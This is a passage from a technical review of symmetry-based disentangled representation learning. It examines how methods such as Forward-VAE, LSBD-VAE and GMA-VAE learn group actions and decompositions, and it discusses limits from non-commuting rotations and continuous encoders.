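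The researchers also fixed most of the entries in the matrices, which guarantees that horizontal and vertical moves act on separate parts of the code. The matrix for a horizontal move has a free 2 × 2 block that can change one pair of numbers and an identity block that leaves the other pair unchanged. For a vertical move, the free block applies to the second pair and the identity block to the first.

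Caselles-Dupré and colleagues trained the model on 15,000 transitions, and the free blocks became the near-rotations by 60° mentioned earlier, with a mean squared error of about 10⁻⁴. They were surprised, because nothing in the loss favors rotations. But the disc's world nearly forces this result, because any 2 × 2 real matrix that returns every code to its start after six steps, and no sooner, is a rotation by 60° in suitable coordinates.

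Without the mask, the code mixed horizontal with vertical position because the forward loss has no term that favours separating them. If a code z with matrices A predicts well, mixing its numbers with an invertible matrix T gives a code Tz, with matrices TAT⁻¹, that predicts equally well.

It is less clear whether the unmasked code was entangled by the definition of Higgins and colleagues. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues judged it by whether changing one number moved the disc along one axis only. A code of the form Tz fails that test even though it still has the separate subspaces the definition requires, because those subspaces don't line up with the individual numbers. A code such as (ωˣ⁺ʸ, ωˣ), which no change of basis can disentangle, also fails it. To tell the two cases apart, one could check whether the matrix for "step right" leaves every code in some plane unchanged, as it must in a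 disentangled four-number code of this world.

The designer uses the mask to specify which moves belong together and how many numbers each group of moves needs. Forward-VAE therefore learns an action for a decomposition it is given, and discovering that decomposition is a separate problem.

In the earlier experiment on guessing a move from the codes before and after it, only Forward-VAE was trained on transitions. The other three encoders, a plain autoencoder and two versions of CCI-VAE with codes of two and four numbers, were trained on stills. Forward-VAE's code had only a modest advantage, and only with shallow decision trees, so the experiment gives little reason to prefer an encoder trained on transitions. The result fits the idea that a good encoder can be learned from stills if something else learns the action.

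### Replacing the mask with a preference

Quessard and colleagues assume that every action is a rotation of the codes in n dimensions, and they supply no mask. They build each action's matrix from simple rotations, one for each pair of coordinates. With n = 4 there are six pairs, so the model learns six angles for each action. The rotation assumption is fairly mild for finite groups, because a change of basis turns any real matrix representation of a finite group into rotations and reflections.

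In training, the model encodes one picture, applies the matrices for the next five actions in turn, and decodes the result after each. It never encodes the later pictures, so its matrices must remain accurate when multiplied together. A penalty sums the squares of each action's rotation angles, leaving out the largest. The penalty is therefore lowest when the matrix rotates a single plane and leaves everything else unchanged.

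In the ball world, this produced the circle code. The up and down actions rotated one plane of the code by 36° in opposite directions, and left and right did the same in another plane. Without the penalty, the model still learned the torus, but each action mixed all four numbers of the code. A harder test used a teapot that rotated in steps of 72° about three axes, in front of a background that could be any of five colours. After training on a single run of 1,000 random actions, three numbers of the code changed with the rotations and two others changed with the colour.

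The penalty separates the intended subgroups only if each action belongs to just one of them. If the ball's only controls were two diagonal moves, the matrices with the lowest penalty would give each diagonal its own plane, and the model would tend to represent the ball's position along the diagonals rather than by row and column.

### Knowing more about the group, or less

Tonnaer and colleagues accept that still images are not enough but argue that adding a few labelled examples is. Their LSBD-VAE learns mostly from unlabelled stills. For a limited number of image pairs, it is also given the transformation between the two images, and it uses these pairs to reduce the simplified version of D_LSBD. However, the designer has to supply the group and its matrices in advance, and also restricts each cyclic part of the code to a circle.

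On the three image sets with two subgroups, a few labelled pairs were enough for good D_LSBD scores with little variation between runs. Random paths through the images also worked. An agent that records its own moves can easily collect such paths, but 50 paths of 100 steps contain about 5,000 moves, more than the 4,096 pictures in each set.

In *Homomorphism Autoencoder*, by contrast, Keurti, Pan and colleagues (2022) gave the learner almost no information about the group. One action may move an object horizontally and vertically at once. The learner receives a signal of 50 numbers that a fixed random network computes from the shifts, but not the size of each shift. The same action always produces the same signal, but the signal has no separate entries for horizontal and vertical movement. A second network learns to turn each signal into a matrix.

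Each training example contains three successive pictures and the two actions between them. The first action's matrix must predict the second picture's code from the first picture's code, and the product of both matrices must predict the third picture's code from the first. Keurti and colleagues proved that minimizing this two-step loss, combined with a loss for reconstructing the pictures, produces a code that meets the first two conditions. They assumed that the pictures reveal the state, that the training paths cover all the possibilities, and that the learner finds the minimum of the combined loss.

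The proof doesn't cover the third condition. To encourage separate parts, the researchers either fixed the number and sizes of the blocks in the matrices or added a penalty that favours blocks. When they used the penalty with an eight-number code for a heart-shaped object, horizontal shifts rotated one plane, vertical shifts rotated another, and the other four numbers went unused. After training on two-step sequences, the model predicted the pictures in 128-step sequences more accurately than a model with Quessard's rotation matrices or an unstructured network.

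However, blocks are not a reliable sign of independent subgroups. When Keurti and colleagues trained the model on a toy rabbit rotating in three dimensions, the penalty produced two blocks, one of three numbers and one of five, even though rotations in three dimensions do not split into independent subgroups. Both blocks responded to all the rotations.

### Learning without action labels

Two papers from 2025 relax different parts of this set-up. *Equivariance by Contrast* (Schmidt, Schneider and Bethge, 2025) removes the action signal. Its learner receives batches of before-and-after pairs, with no information about the transformation except that it is the same for every pair in a batch. This suits some scientific data. For example, a biologist may have measured many cells before and after giving them the same drug, without knowing what the drug does to them.

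The method estimates a matrix from the codes of the pairs by least squares, choosing the matrix with the smallest total squared prediction error. It then applies this matrix to the code of a new picture and has to pick the correct result from thousands of wrong ones, without using a decoder. If the true state is a vector x that transforms linearly, and the data are varied enough, the learned code is Lx for some invertible matrix L. The unmasked Forward-VAE had the same ambiguity. The method recovers the linear action, but the parts may not line up with the coordinate axes and still have to be found.

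On artificial data with transformations in three dimensions, the codes accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the true states. Another test used pictures of small shapes with 40 orientations and 32 × 32 positions. In a search of 20,000 candidates for the result of a transformation, the right picture was among the five nearest 99.9% of the time. The figure was 0.4% for a standard contrastive model, which learns to ignore the transformations.

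An object's shape and size, which the transformations leave unchanged, were harder to identify from the new code. A simple classifier could identify them 74% of the time, compared with almost 100% for the standard model. With more different objects, the accuracy fell to around 20%. The method also needed about six to eight times as many pairs for each transformation as the theory requires.

Swarnali, Zhang and Hossain (2025), in *Learning Group Actions In Disentangled Latent Image Representations*, kept the labels but made the mask learnable. Each training example consists of an image, a transformed version and the transformation between them. The mask is a list of zeros and ones that selects which numbers in an image's code the transformation may change. One loss penalises any change in the other numbers. Another applies the transformation to the selected part of the first image's code and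 compares the result with the same part of the second image's code. They tested this on rotations of handwritten digits, brain scans, adrenal glands and aeroplanes, and report better image reconstruction and classification.

This mask separates what moves from what stays still, but not one subgroup from another. One of the tests is also weak, because a mask that selected every number would pass it. Swarnali and colleagues count the separation as successful if a classifier does about as well with the moving part as with the whole code, and worse with the unmoving part. If the mask selected everything, the moving part would be the whole code and the unmoving part would be empty. Their other test, which swaps parts between images and decodes the results, is more informative.

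### Stills plus an assumption

Other researchers have kept to still images and added an assumption about the symmetries. Zhu, Xu and Tao (2021), in *Commutative Lie Group VAE for Disentanglement Learning*, treat every picture as a transformed version of one standard picture. The code for a picture is the transformation that produces it, written as a matrix:

g(t) = exp(t₁A₁ + … + tₘAₘ).

Here exp is the matrix exponential, which turns a direction of change into a full transformation. For example, with a suitable 2 × 2 matrix A, exp(tA) is a rotation by the angle t. The encoder finds the numbers t₁, …, tₘ for each picture, while all the pictures share the matrices A₁, …, Aₘ.

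The exponential of a sum is generally not the product of the exponentials, so the numbers could interfere with one another. But if AᵢAⱼ = AⱼAᵢ for every pair, then

g(t) = exp(t₁A₁) · … · exp(tₘAₘ),

and each number controls its own subgroup. Zhu and colleagues therefore built this condition into training. They report results as good as the best then available on dSprites and on 3DShapes, a set of simple rendered scenes. They acknowledge that the method cannot represent the rotations of a solid object about three axes, which do not commute.

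*Towards Building A Group-based Unsupervised Representation Disentanglement Framework* (Tao, Ren and colleagues, 2021) also assumes that every property runs through a cycle of n steps and that the cycles commute. To act on a picture, the model encodes it, adds 1 to one of the numbers in the encoding, and decodes the result. One penalty applies if changing the order of two such steps changes the resulting picture. Another applies if n steps on the same number do not restore the original picture.

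They trained 1,800 models, with and without these penalties, on five data sets. The penalties usually raised the older disentanglement scores, though by very different amounts. On dSprites, the average DCI score rose from 0.23 to 0.46 for one standard model (β-VAE) but only from 0.35 to 0.36 for another (β-TCVAE).

Better scores do not show that the assumed action exists in the world. Tao and colleagues tried cycles of 5, 10 and 15 steps with one model and got average DCI scores of 0.34, 0.38 and 0.38, so the scores hardly depended on the cycle length. In another test, the model's pictures of an object went through ten steps of size and then started again. The designers supplied that cycle, since nothing in a collection of still images suggests that the smallest size follows the largest. Tao and colleagues concede that their method does not solve the problem Locatello and colleagues had identified,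 which is how to choose between rival sets of factors.

*Disentangling by Subspace Diffusion* (Pfau, Higgins and colleagues, 2020) uses a different kind of extra information, the true distances between nearby states. Its algorithm, GEOMANCER, relies on how an arrow changes when you carry it round a closed loop without twisting it. If you carry an arrow from the north pole of a sphere to the equator, a quarter of the way round the equator, and back to the pole, it comes back turned by 90°. On a flat surface, it would come back unchanged.

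Suppose a state consists of an object's orientation and the direction of a lamp. An arrow representing a change in orientation may point in a different direction after being carried around a loop, but it will still represent a change in orientation, never in lighting. GEOMANCER looks for sets of directions that never mix, using the average behaviour of random walks because checking every loop is impossible. The method requires that carrying an arrow around loops within each factor can turn it, as happens with rotations in three dimensions. This doesn't happen with the cyclic positions and hues in the grid world, so GEOMANCER suits different symmetries from the method of Zhu and colleagues.

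Pfau and colleagues tested the method on pictures of a toy rabbit and a dragon in every orientation and lit from every direction. The table gives the average angle, in radians, between the directions the method found and the true ones.

| What GEOMANCER received | Rabbit | Dragon |
|---|---|---|
| true states | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| codes built from the true nearest neighbours | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| true states after a random linear transformation | 1.42 | 1.26 |
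| pixels | 1.25 | 1.26 |
| codes from a β-VAE | 1.30 | 1.15 |
| chance | 1.26 | 1.26 |

The random linear transformation distorted the distances, and the result was no better than chance. Still images can therefore reveal the factors if the distances are right, but Pfau and colleagues had no way to learn those distances from the images.

These methods are consistent with the theorem that stills alone do not determine the action, because each adds an assumption that rules out some of the rival worlds. In the example with four hues, if we know that every transformation preserves the distances between hues on the circle, the order 0→2→1→3→0 is impossible, because it takes opposite hues to neighbouring ones. Only the original order and its reverse remain. The circle code is a good code for both, but an agent that wants a particular hue still has to press the button once to find out which way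 it turns the hue.

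## Which decomposition of the symmetry group is the right one?

An agent can learn how the symmetry group acts by taking actions and recording the results. To learn a disentangled representation, it also needs a decomposition of the group into subgroups. Many groups can be decomposed in several ways, and a representation that is disentangled with respect to one decomposition may not be with respect to another.

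Higgins and colleagues recognise that a symmetry group can be decomposed in more than one way, and they assume that the structure of the world dictates a "natural" decomposition. In their grid world, they consider it natural to separate position from colour, and possible but unnatural to use subgroups that mix the two. However, they do not define "natural". One could object that they have only replaced one vague question, about which factors are the real ones, with another about which subgroups are.

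### Six ways to split nine transformations

A small example shows that the group alone does not determine which decomposition to use. In the grid world without its rows, a state is a column x and a hue c, each numbered 0, 1 or 2. The group has nine members (i, k), each of which moves the object i steps right and advances its hue by k. This group is C₃ × C₃, where C_N is the cyclic group with N members, such as the moves round a ring of N cells.

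Each of the eight members that do something returns every state to its start after three repetitions, so it belongs to a subgroup of three. Each such subgroup contains two of the eight, so there are four subgroups. This agrees with the general count in ProofWiki's *Non-Cyclic Group of Order p^2 has p+3 Subgroups*, which includes the whole group and the subgroup that contains only the do-nothing transformation. The four subgroups come from repeating one of these moves:

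- step right
- advance the hue
- do both at once
- step right and turn the hue back

Any two of the four subgroups share only the do-nothing transformation and together produce all nine members of the group, so they form a direct product. This gives six ways to split the group, each with its own disentangled code (all sums and differences wrap round).

| First subgroup | Second subgroup | Disentangled code |
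|---|---|---|
| step right | advance hue | (x, c) |
| step right | both at once | (x − c, c) |
| step right | step right, hue back | (x + c, c) |
| advance hue | both at once | (x − c, x) |
| advance hue | step right, hue back | (x + c, x) |
| both at once | step right, hue back | (x + c, x − c) |

In the second row, a step right adds 1 to x − c and leaves c unchanged. Stepping right and changing the colour at once adds 1 to both x and c, so x − c stays the same and only c changes. The code (x − c, c) therefore meets all three conditions, although its first number mixes position with colour. Under this division, (x, c) fails if its two numbers are the parts, because the combined action changes both of them.

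The linear definition has the same problem. The code (ωˣ⁺ʸ, ωˣ) for column and row was entangled in every basis, but it is linearly disentangled if one subgroup consists of vertical steps and the other of diagonal moves right and down, because each subgroup then changes only one of the two numbers. With columns, rows and hues together, there are 234 ways to split the group into three subgroups of three members each.

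We cannot choose between (x, c) and (x − c, c) by studying how the group acts. If we write u for x − c and describe each state by (u, c), we again have two three-valued properties, and each subgroup changes one and leaves the other alone. Any reason to prefer one description has to come from something else, such as what the pictures look like, what a task requires or what the agent can do.

Higgins and colleagues expect an agent to find useful decompositions through *active perception*, by acting in the world and discovering which aspects stay the same under which transformations. In this example, that isn't enough to choose a decomposition, because each of the four subgroups leaves one three-valued quantity unchanged (c, x, x − c or x + c). They suggest that an agent could use gravity to separate vertical from horizontal movements, but gravity is additional information that is not part of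 the group of movements. They leave the search for a method to future work.

### Which cycles split

A decomposition can also be finer than columns, rows and hues. Higgins and colleagues mistakenly write that C_N may split into smaller subgroups whenever N is not prime, and they give N = 4 as an example. Splitting C₄ into a direct product would require two different subgroups of two members, but C₄ has only one, which in a ring of four cells consists of the two-cell move and the do-nothing move (Groupprops, *Central factor not implies direct factor*).

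C_N also does not split when N is 8, 9 or any other power of a prime. MathReference, an online mathematics text, lists these cyclic groups among those that do not split. C_N splits exactly when N has at least two different prime factors. We can then write N as a product mn, where m and n have no common prime factor, and C_N has the same structure as C_m × C_n (Encyclopedia of Mathematics, *Krull-Remak-Schmidt theorem*).

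The smallest cyclic group that splits into smaller factors is C₆, which splits into C₂ × C₃. In a ring of six cells, one subgroup contains moves of 0 and 3 cells, and the other contains moves of 0, 2 and 4. A one-cell move combines a move of 3 with a move of 4, since seven cells are a full lap plus one.

Higgins and colleagues thought that splitting each of the three cycles in two would produce six subspaces, three of them redundant. But with six columns, a code that loses no information needs both subspaces for the column. One records whether the column number is odd or even, and the other its remainder after division by 3. If either were removed, different columns would share a code.

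The finer division also changes which codes count as disentangled. The circle code for six columns is disentangled with respect to columns, rows and hues, but not with respect to the finer division, because C₂ and C₃ both rotate the same complex number. The code ((−1)ˣ, ωˣ) is disentangled with respect to the finer division, but few people would describe a position by its remainders modulo 2 and 3. Splitting the group as far as possible is therefore not a reliable way to find the natural decomposition.

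### When a full splitting is unique

In a full splitting, no factor can be split any further. *Uniqueness of Decomposition, Factorisations, G-Groups and Polynomials* (Facchini and Şahinkaya, 2018) reviews results on such splittings. By the Krull–Remak–Schmidt theorem, any two full splittings of a finite group have the same number of factors, and the factors can be paired so that the two in each pair have the same structure. The theorem does not determine which subgroups the factors are. Groupprops' *Krull-Remak-Schmidt theorem* compares groups like C₃ × C₃ to vector spaces, in which the number of axes is fixed but their directions are not.

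The *centre* of a group is the set of members that commute with every member. In 1911, Robert Remak proved that one full splitting can be turned into any other by a relabelling of the group that respects composition and multiplies each member by something in the centre. If the centre contains only the do-nothing transformation, this relabelling changes nothing, so the full splitting is unique. For the three tables that each hold a cube and a pyramid, only the do-nothing reshuffling commutes with all the others, so the only full splitting has one factor for cubes and one for pyramids.

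A trivial centre guarantees that a group has only one full splitting, but it isn't necessary. Every member of C₆ is in the centre, yet C₆ has only one full splitting. Remak's theorem can be used to show that a second full splitting exists exactly when we can attach to each member of one factor a member of another factor's centre, in a way that respects composition and doesn't attach "do nothing" every time. In C₃ × C₃, for example, we can attach a hue change to each horizontal step, so that "step right" becomes "step right and change the hue". This is impossible in C₂ × C₃. Doing the C₂ move twice does nothing, so whatever we attach to it must also do nothing when done twice, and only the do-nothing member of C₃ has that property.

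If the lengths of two cyclic properties share a factor greater than 1, the group can be fully split in several ways. This includes every grid with equal numbers of columns and rows, unless there is only one of each. Even when there is only one full splitting, we can still choose to merge some of its parts, for example by treating column and row together as position.

### Letting the actions decide

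One way to choose a decomposition is to look at what the agent's actions do. In *Learning Abstract World Models with a Group-Structured Latent Space*, the designer does this by hand. Dang-Nhu and colleagues (ICLR 2026) wanted the agent to work out for itself which actions belong together.

Their agent has a finite list of actions, each a member of G. The list need not include inverses. The agent learns from transitions. Besides requiring that the pictures reveal the state, they make two assumptions:

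- **Each action belongs to one subgroup.** "Step right" and "advance the hue" satisfy this for the division into columns and hues, but a button that does both at once does not.
- **Another action, or a repetition of one of the two, links any two actions in the same subgroup.** If g and g′ are different actions in the same subgroup, there is an available action u such that g = uᵐg′ or g = g′uᵐ, or the same with g and g′ exchanged. The number of repetitions m is at most a fixed M. With M = 2, this links "step right" to "step left", because one step left and two steps right make one step right.

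They include the second assumption because the first does not settle every case. Their example compares a 2 × 3 grid that wraps round with a ring of six cells. In the grid, one button moves the object along the two-cell direction and the other moves it along the three-cell direction. In the ring, the first button moves it three cells and the second moves it two. If we match grid position (i, j) with ring cell 3i + 2j (mod 6), the buttons have identical effects in both worlds, so the agent cannot tell whether it has one action in each of two subgroups or two actions in a single subgroup.

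The second assumption rules out the ring. Moves of two and three cells differ by one cell, but repeating either move never produces a one-cell move in either direction. No available action links the two buttons, so the method puts them in separate subgroups. Dang-Nhu and colleagues chose this assumption as a compromise between covering many practical cases and keeping the computation manageable.

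### Grouping the actions

The method first trains A-VAE (action-based VAE), a network with an encoder, a decoder and one unrestricted matrix A_g for each action g. Its loss penalises reconstruction and prediction errors, as Forward-VAE's does, but omits the usual VAE penalty on the codes, so both errors can approach zero together. The resulting code may be entangled, but the matrices show how the actions combine.

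The second step measures how far apart two actions are:

d(g, g′) = the smallest value of ‖A_g − A_uᵐ A_g′‖ over all available u and all m from 1 to M,

also trying the other three ways of linking g and g′. Here ‖A‖ is the average length of the vector A h(x) over the pictures x. For example, take the circle code for a 3 × 3 grid with actions right, left, up and down, and M = 2. The distance between right and left is 0, because two steps right after one step left have the same matrix as one step right. No such combination turns up into right. The best attempts miss by one step along one axis, and neighbouring points on the circle are about 1.73 apart, so the distance is 1.73.

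The algorithm starts with each action in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters. The distance between two clusters is the largest distance between a member of one and a member of the other. The algorithm stops when the distance between the two closest clusters exceeds a threshold.

Dang-Nhu and colleagues proved that this method recovers the correct grouping at some point in training if their assumptions hold, the world is finite, the data include every possible transition, and the loss approaches its minimum. If two actions are in the same subgroup, some combination of actions gives two routes that lead from any given state to the same end state. The codes predicted along the two routes then differ only by accumulated prediction error, which shrinks towards zero. If the actions are in different subgroups, the two routes lead to different states. The codes of different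 states move further apart during training, because the network adds a fixed amount of noise to each code and the decoder still has to tell them apart. Eventually a threshold on the distance between the two predicted codes separates the two cases. The proof gives a formula for this threshold, but Dang-Nhu and colleagues used the size of the noise, 0.1, in their experiments because it worked better.

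The method gives a sensible result for the earlier example of a lamp with two switches. Both switches have the same effect, so the distance between them is 0 once the network has learned their matrices. The algorithm therefore puts them in one cluster, which amounts to describing the lamp by a single toggle.

### Learning the separate parts

The last step trains a second network, GMA-VAE (group-masked action-based VAE). It uses a mask like Forward-VAE's, but learns the mask instead of getting it from the designer. To do this, it learns which numbers in the code to assign to each cluster from the previous step.

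At first, each number belongs partly to every cluster. A penalty gradually forces it to belong to just one. When Dang-Nhu and colleagues applied this penalty at full strength from the start, the network assigned numbers to clusters before it had learned anything else, so the assignments were random. They therefore set a target for how spread out each number's membership should be across the clusters, and lowered it to zero during training.

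They proved that an encoder that reduces this loss to zero is linearly disentangled, provided that the pictures reveal the state, each action belongs to one subgroup, the group is finite and the data include every transition. The guarantee applies to the subgroups that the available actions generate, which may be smaller than those of G. It also requires that the loss can reach zero. In the earlier row of three cups, with shuffling and repainting as separate subgroups, only a constant code is disentangled, so no network can both separate the parts and rebuild the pictures.

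### What the experiments found

The four main test settings were:

- **FLC:** a disc with 5 × 5 positions and a cycle of three colours.
- **FLP:** the same disc, with actions that rearrange its red, green and blue values in any order.
- **COIL2:** photographs of two objects that can swap places and rotate through seven and five angles.
- **COIL3:** three such objects, with all six orders and five, five and three angles.

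The clustering algorithm recovered the intended decomposition in every run. For FLC, FLP and COIL3, other decompositions were possible, because each contains a C₅ × C₅ that splits in 15 ways. COIL2 has only one full decomposition, because its factors have 2, 7 and 5 members, so it tests the algorithm but not the objection about rival decompositions.

Dang-Nhu and colleagues also tested their method on three or four objects with less convenient actions, such as rotating an object by one or three units but never back. The method still found the right groups when the data contained only two randomly chosen actions for each state. It was less reliable across other training settings. On COIL2, a few networks predicted well but grouped the actions wrongly, so the researchers suggest training several networks and using the grouping most common among the best predictors.

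The table shows DCI scores, for which 1 is best, averaged over five runs.

| Method | FLC | FLP | COIL2 | COIL3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSBD-VAE, with the true matrices supplied | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| LSBD-VAE, with learned matrices | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.75 |
| Quessard and colleagues | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| A-VAE | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.15 |
| GMA-VAE | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

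GMA-VAE did at least as well as the method that receives the true matrices. Four standard models trained on still images scored no more than 0.50 in any of these settings. However, GMA-VAE received some information about the group, because Dang-Nhu and colleagues set its code to the shortest length that the true group allows. An agent exploring an unknown world would not know this length.

They also explain some of the failures of Quessard and colleagues' method. If one object has seven angles and another has five, all 35 combinations fit on a single circle, because C₇ × C₅ has the same structure as C₃₅. Each action can then rotate only one plane, which satisfies the method's penalty, but the actions on both objects rotate the same plane, so the code is entangled. The method also allows only rotations, which suits permutations poorly. Representing the six orders of three objects takes three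 numbers if the matrices must be rotations, but only two if they can also be reflections.

### Whether disentangling improved prediction

Earlier studies gave mixed evidence that disentangled codes are useful. Dang-Nhu and colleagues tested two possible benefits on COIL2 and COIL3.

In the first test, each model encoded one picture, applied a long sequence of actions to the code and predicted the final picture. The models with entangled codes predicted well over short sequences, but their errors soon grew, and A-VAE's codes eventually became too large for the computer to represent. Disentangled models with learned matrices stayed accurate over much longer sequences. The error of LSBD-VAE with the true matrices did not grow, because its matrices multiply exactly as the group requires. Disentangling and accurate matrices therefore both matter for predicting over long sequences.

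In the second test, the training data showed objects rotating only when they were in the rightmost place. The models then had to predict what happens when an object rotates elsewhere. The table gives the prediction errors on COIL2. Quessard and colleagues' method has two rows because only some of its runs produced disentangled codes.

| Model | Kinds of transition seen in training | Unseen kinds |
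|---|---|---|
| GMA-VAE (disentangled) | 6.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| A-VAE (entangled) | 6.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.05 |
| Quessard and colleagues, disentangled runs | 5.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Quessard and colleagues, entangled runs | 5.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.02 |

GMA-VAE and A-VAE were about equally accurate on transitions seen in training, but A-VAE's error on new ones was about 800 times as large. In a disentangled code, the same block of numbers rotates an object wherever it is, so what the model learns in one place applies in the others. An unrestricted matrix can fit the training data and still act differently on codes it wasn't trained on.

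The comparison between GMA-VAE and A-VAE is not entirely fair, because A-VAE's code had 13 numbers and its matrices had many more free entries. The two rows for Quessard and colleagues are better evidence, since the same method generalised only when its code was disentangled. The benefit of disentanglement is clear here, but only on simple images whose changes fit the definition.

### Does this answer the objection?

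Dang-Nhu and colleagues assume that each action belongs to one subgroup, and they acknowledge that this is a strong assumption that restricts the method to certain environments. They also acknowledge that the full method trains two networks from scratch, and that they did not test it in realistic settings that challenge its assumptions. The clustering step does not extend to continuous groups, so they had to supply the decomposition when they applied GMA-VAE to a robot arm that rotates continuously about two axes.

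They reply that competing methods also need each action to come from a single subgroup. To test this, they changed COIL2 so that each action combined members of two or three subgroups. The Independence score of Quessard and colleagues' method fell from 0.94 to 0.83 with two subgroups and 0.74 with three, and LSBD-VAE's fell from 0.99 to 0.84 and 0.69. These results show that the assumption is common, but it is still just as strong.

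The assumption makes the "true" decomposition depend on which buttons the agent has. If the agent in the nine-state world of columns and hues has one button for "step right" and another for "advance the hue", the method puts them in separate clusters and learns a code that separates column from hue. If the second button instead does both at once, no repetition of either button links the two, so the method again finds two clusters and both assumptions hold. The theorems then guarantee a code whose parts correspond to x − c and c, where x is the column and c is the hue, even though the states, the pictures and the group have not changed.

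If the agent has all three buttons, the method finds no suitable decomposition. The button that does both is linked to each of the other two, which are not linked to each other. No division into two subgroups assigns every button to a single subgroup, so the theorems do not apply.

Adding a button can also merge parts. In the ring of six cells, buttons for two-cell and three-cell moves produce two clusters. A third button for a one-cell move links every pair, so the method treats the ring as a single cycle.

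In one version of their abstract, Dang-Nhu and colleagues say that they identify the true "symmetry group decomposition". The version on the conference website uses "action group decomposition" instead, which is more accurate because the method finds the division that matches the agent's actions. The objection therefore now applies to the choice of actions rather than the choice of subgroups.

This is still progress, because an agent can test which of its actions belong together, whereas nobody has a test for which decomposition is natural. Whether the resulting decomposition is the right one depends on what it is for. Higgins and colleagues say that different tasks may benefit from different decompositions, since finding a forest does not require representing each tree. For an agent whose buttons are "step right" and "do both at once", the code (x − c, c) is convenient for planning, because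 each button changes one number. A person who wants to read the object's position and hue from separate parts of the code would have to give the agent buttons that change them separately.

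## What if symmetries affect one another or leave some images unchanged?

Sometimes no choice of buttons gives a person the separate parts they want. Suppose an agent has three buttons, and each turns an object by 90° about one of the axes x, y and z. An arrow painted on the object points along z. If the agent turns the object about x first, the arrow ends up along the y-axis, and a turn about y leaves it there. If the agent turns the object about y first, the arrow ends up along the x-axis, and a turn about x leaves it there. The final orientation depends on the order, so these turns do not commute.

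The rotations of an object in three dimensions form a group called SO(3). Higgins and colleagues note that the rotations about the x, y and z axes form three subgroups, that any two of these share only the identity, and that together they generate the whole group. SO(3) is still not the direct product of these subgroups, because that would require rotations about different axes to commute, and they generally don't.

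Choosing other subgroups does not help, because SO(3) is not a direct product of smaller groups. If a factor of a direct product contains a transformation a, it also contains gag⁻¹ for every g in the group. In SO(3), gag⁻¹ is a rotation by the same angle as a, and a suitable g gives any axis. So a factor that contains one non-identity rotation contains rotations by that angle about every axis, and combining these gives all of SO(3).

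The definition therefore keeps an object's whole orientation in one part of the code. It still allows a separate part for colour, because turning an object commutes with repainting it. For example, a code could store the nine entries of the matrix that rotates the object from a reference orientation to its present one, and some numbers for the colour. Rotating the object by g multiplies the matrix by g, which is a linear operation, and doesn't change the colour numbers. Finding such a split from data is harder. In 2020, Pfau and colleagues wrote that a general algorithm for factorising non-commutative groups without supervision "remains elusive".

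Flat pictures have a similar problem. Suppose a face is in the middle of a picture. If we slide the face to the right and then rotate the picture 90° anticlockwise about its centre, the face ends up above the centre. If we rotate the picture first and then slide the face, it ends up to the right of the centre.

*Commutativity and Disentanglement from the Manifold Perspective* (Qiu, 2022) treats disentangled latents as local coordinates on the surface that the data form, and proves that independent continuous factors can serve as such coordinates if and only if they commute. In Qiu's face example, sliding and turning do not commute. If a program slides the face and then turns the picture by 45°, changing the number for horizontal position moves the face diagonally. If the program turns the picture first, changing the number for rotation turns the face about its nose instead of the picture's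 centre.

That second program suggests a fix for pictures of a single object. Turning an object about its own centre changes only its orientation, and sliding it changes only its position. These changes commute, so a code with one part for position and another for orientation is disentangled with respect to them. Moving the pivot does not help in three dimensions, where turns about different axes do not commute even when the axes pass through the same point.

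### A correct verdict or a narrow definition?

Higgins and colleagues consider the conclusion about SO(3) correct. In their view, rotations about the three axes are factors of variation but are not independent. How a rotation about x changes the other two angles depends on the object's current orientation, so no representation could give each axis a part that rotations about the other axes leave unchanged. Qiu's theorem supports their view because it gives a similar result under a different definition.

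Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Deny (2021), in *Addressing the Topological Defects of Disentanglement via Distributed Operators*, argue instead that the definition conflates the aim of isolating the factors with one method of doing so, which is to give each factor its own subspace. A definition that cannot separate rotation from translation is of limited use, because these are among the most common changes in images.

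The group of slides and turns about a picture's centre cannot be split into independent parts, so the 2018 definition correctly assigns all of it to one part of the representation. But the definition sets no further requirements within that part, so a code that lists position and orientation separately and a code that scrambles them both pass.

### The image with only one shifted copy

Bouchacourt and colleagues raise another objection, which applies even to a single kind of transformation. They consider codes with two parts. The *pose* part records where an image lies in its orbit, and the *identity* part records which orbit it belongs to. For rotated handwritten digits, the pose is the angle, and the identity is the digit and the handwriting. Swarnali and colleagues were still pursuing such a division in 2025, with their learned mask.

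The simplest example in the 2021 paper uses images with three pixels and shifts that wrap around. Shifting the image (a, b, c) gives (c, a, b) and then (b, c, a), so most orbits contain three images and the pose part needs three values. For the pose part to reveal nothing about identity, it must use the same three values in every orbit. But the all-black image (0, 0, 0) is alone in its orbit, so an encoder can give that orbit only one pose value.

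Even if we leave out the images whose pixels are all equal, no *continuous* encoder works. An encoder is continuous if a small enough change to the image makes only a small change to the code, as is normally true of neural networks. Suppose we gradually raise t from 0 to 1 in the image (1 − t, t, 0), so that the first pixel fades out while the second fades in. None of the images along the way has three equal pixels. The pose part can take only three separate values, and a continuous encoder cannot jump between them, so the pose must stay the same. Yet the final image, (0, 1, 0), is a shifted copy of the first, (1, 0, 0), and should have a different pose.

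Bouchacourt and colleagues proved in general that a continuous encoder cannot disentangle a finite group acting on ℝᴺ, the space of all images with N pixels, into separate subspaces. The proof resembles the fading example. The pose part can take only as many values as the group has members, and these values are separate points. Because the space of all images is connected, a continuous map cannot send it onto two or more separate points.

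Their next example shows the problem in practice. An equilateral triangle looks the same after a 120° turn. If we move one corner very slightly, it looks almost the same after the turn, but it now has a definite orientation. The pose part must therefore assign clearly different values to two nearly identical pictures. The same happens near every image that some transformation leaves unchanged.

They also argue, mistakenly, that the identity part cannot be differentiable at such images. For two-pixel images (a, b) whose pixels the group can swap, the code (a + b, ab) is the same for (a, b) and (b, a), differs for every other pair of images, and is differentiable everywhere. Their argument shows that certain small changes to a symmetric image have the same first-order effect on the identity part. The second-order effects can still differ, so only the pose part has unavoidable jumps.

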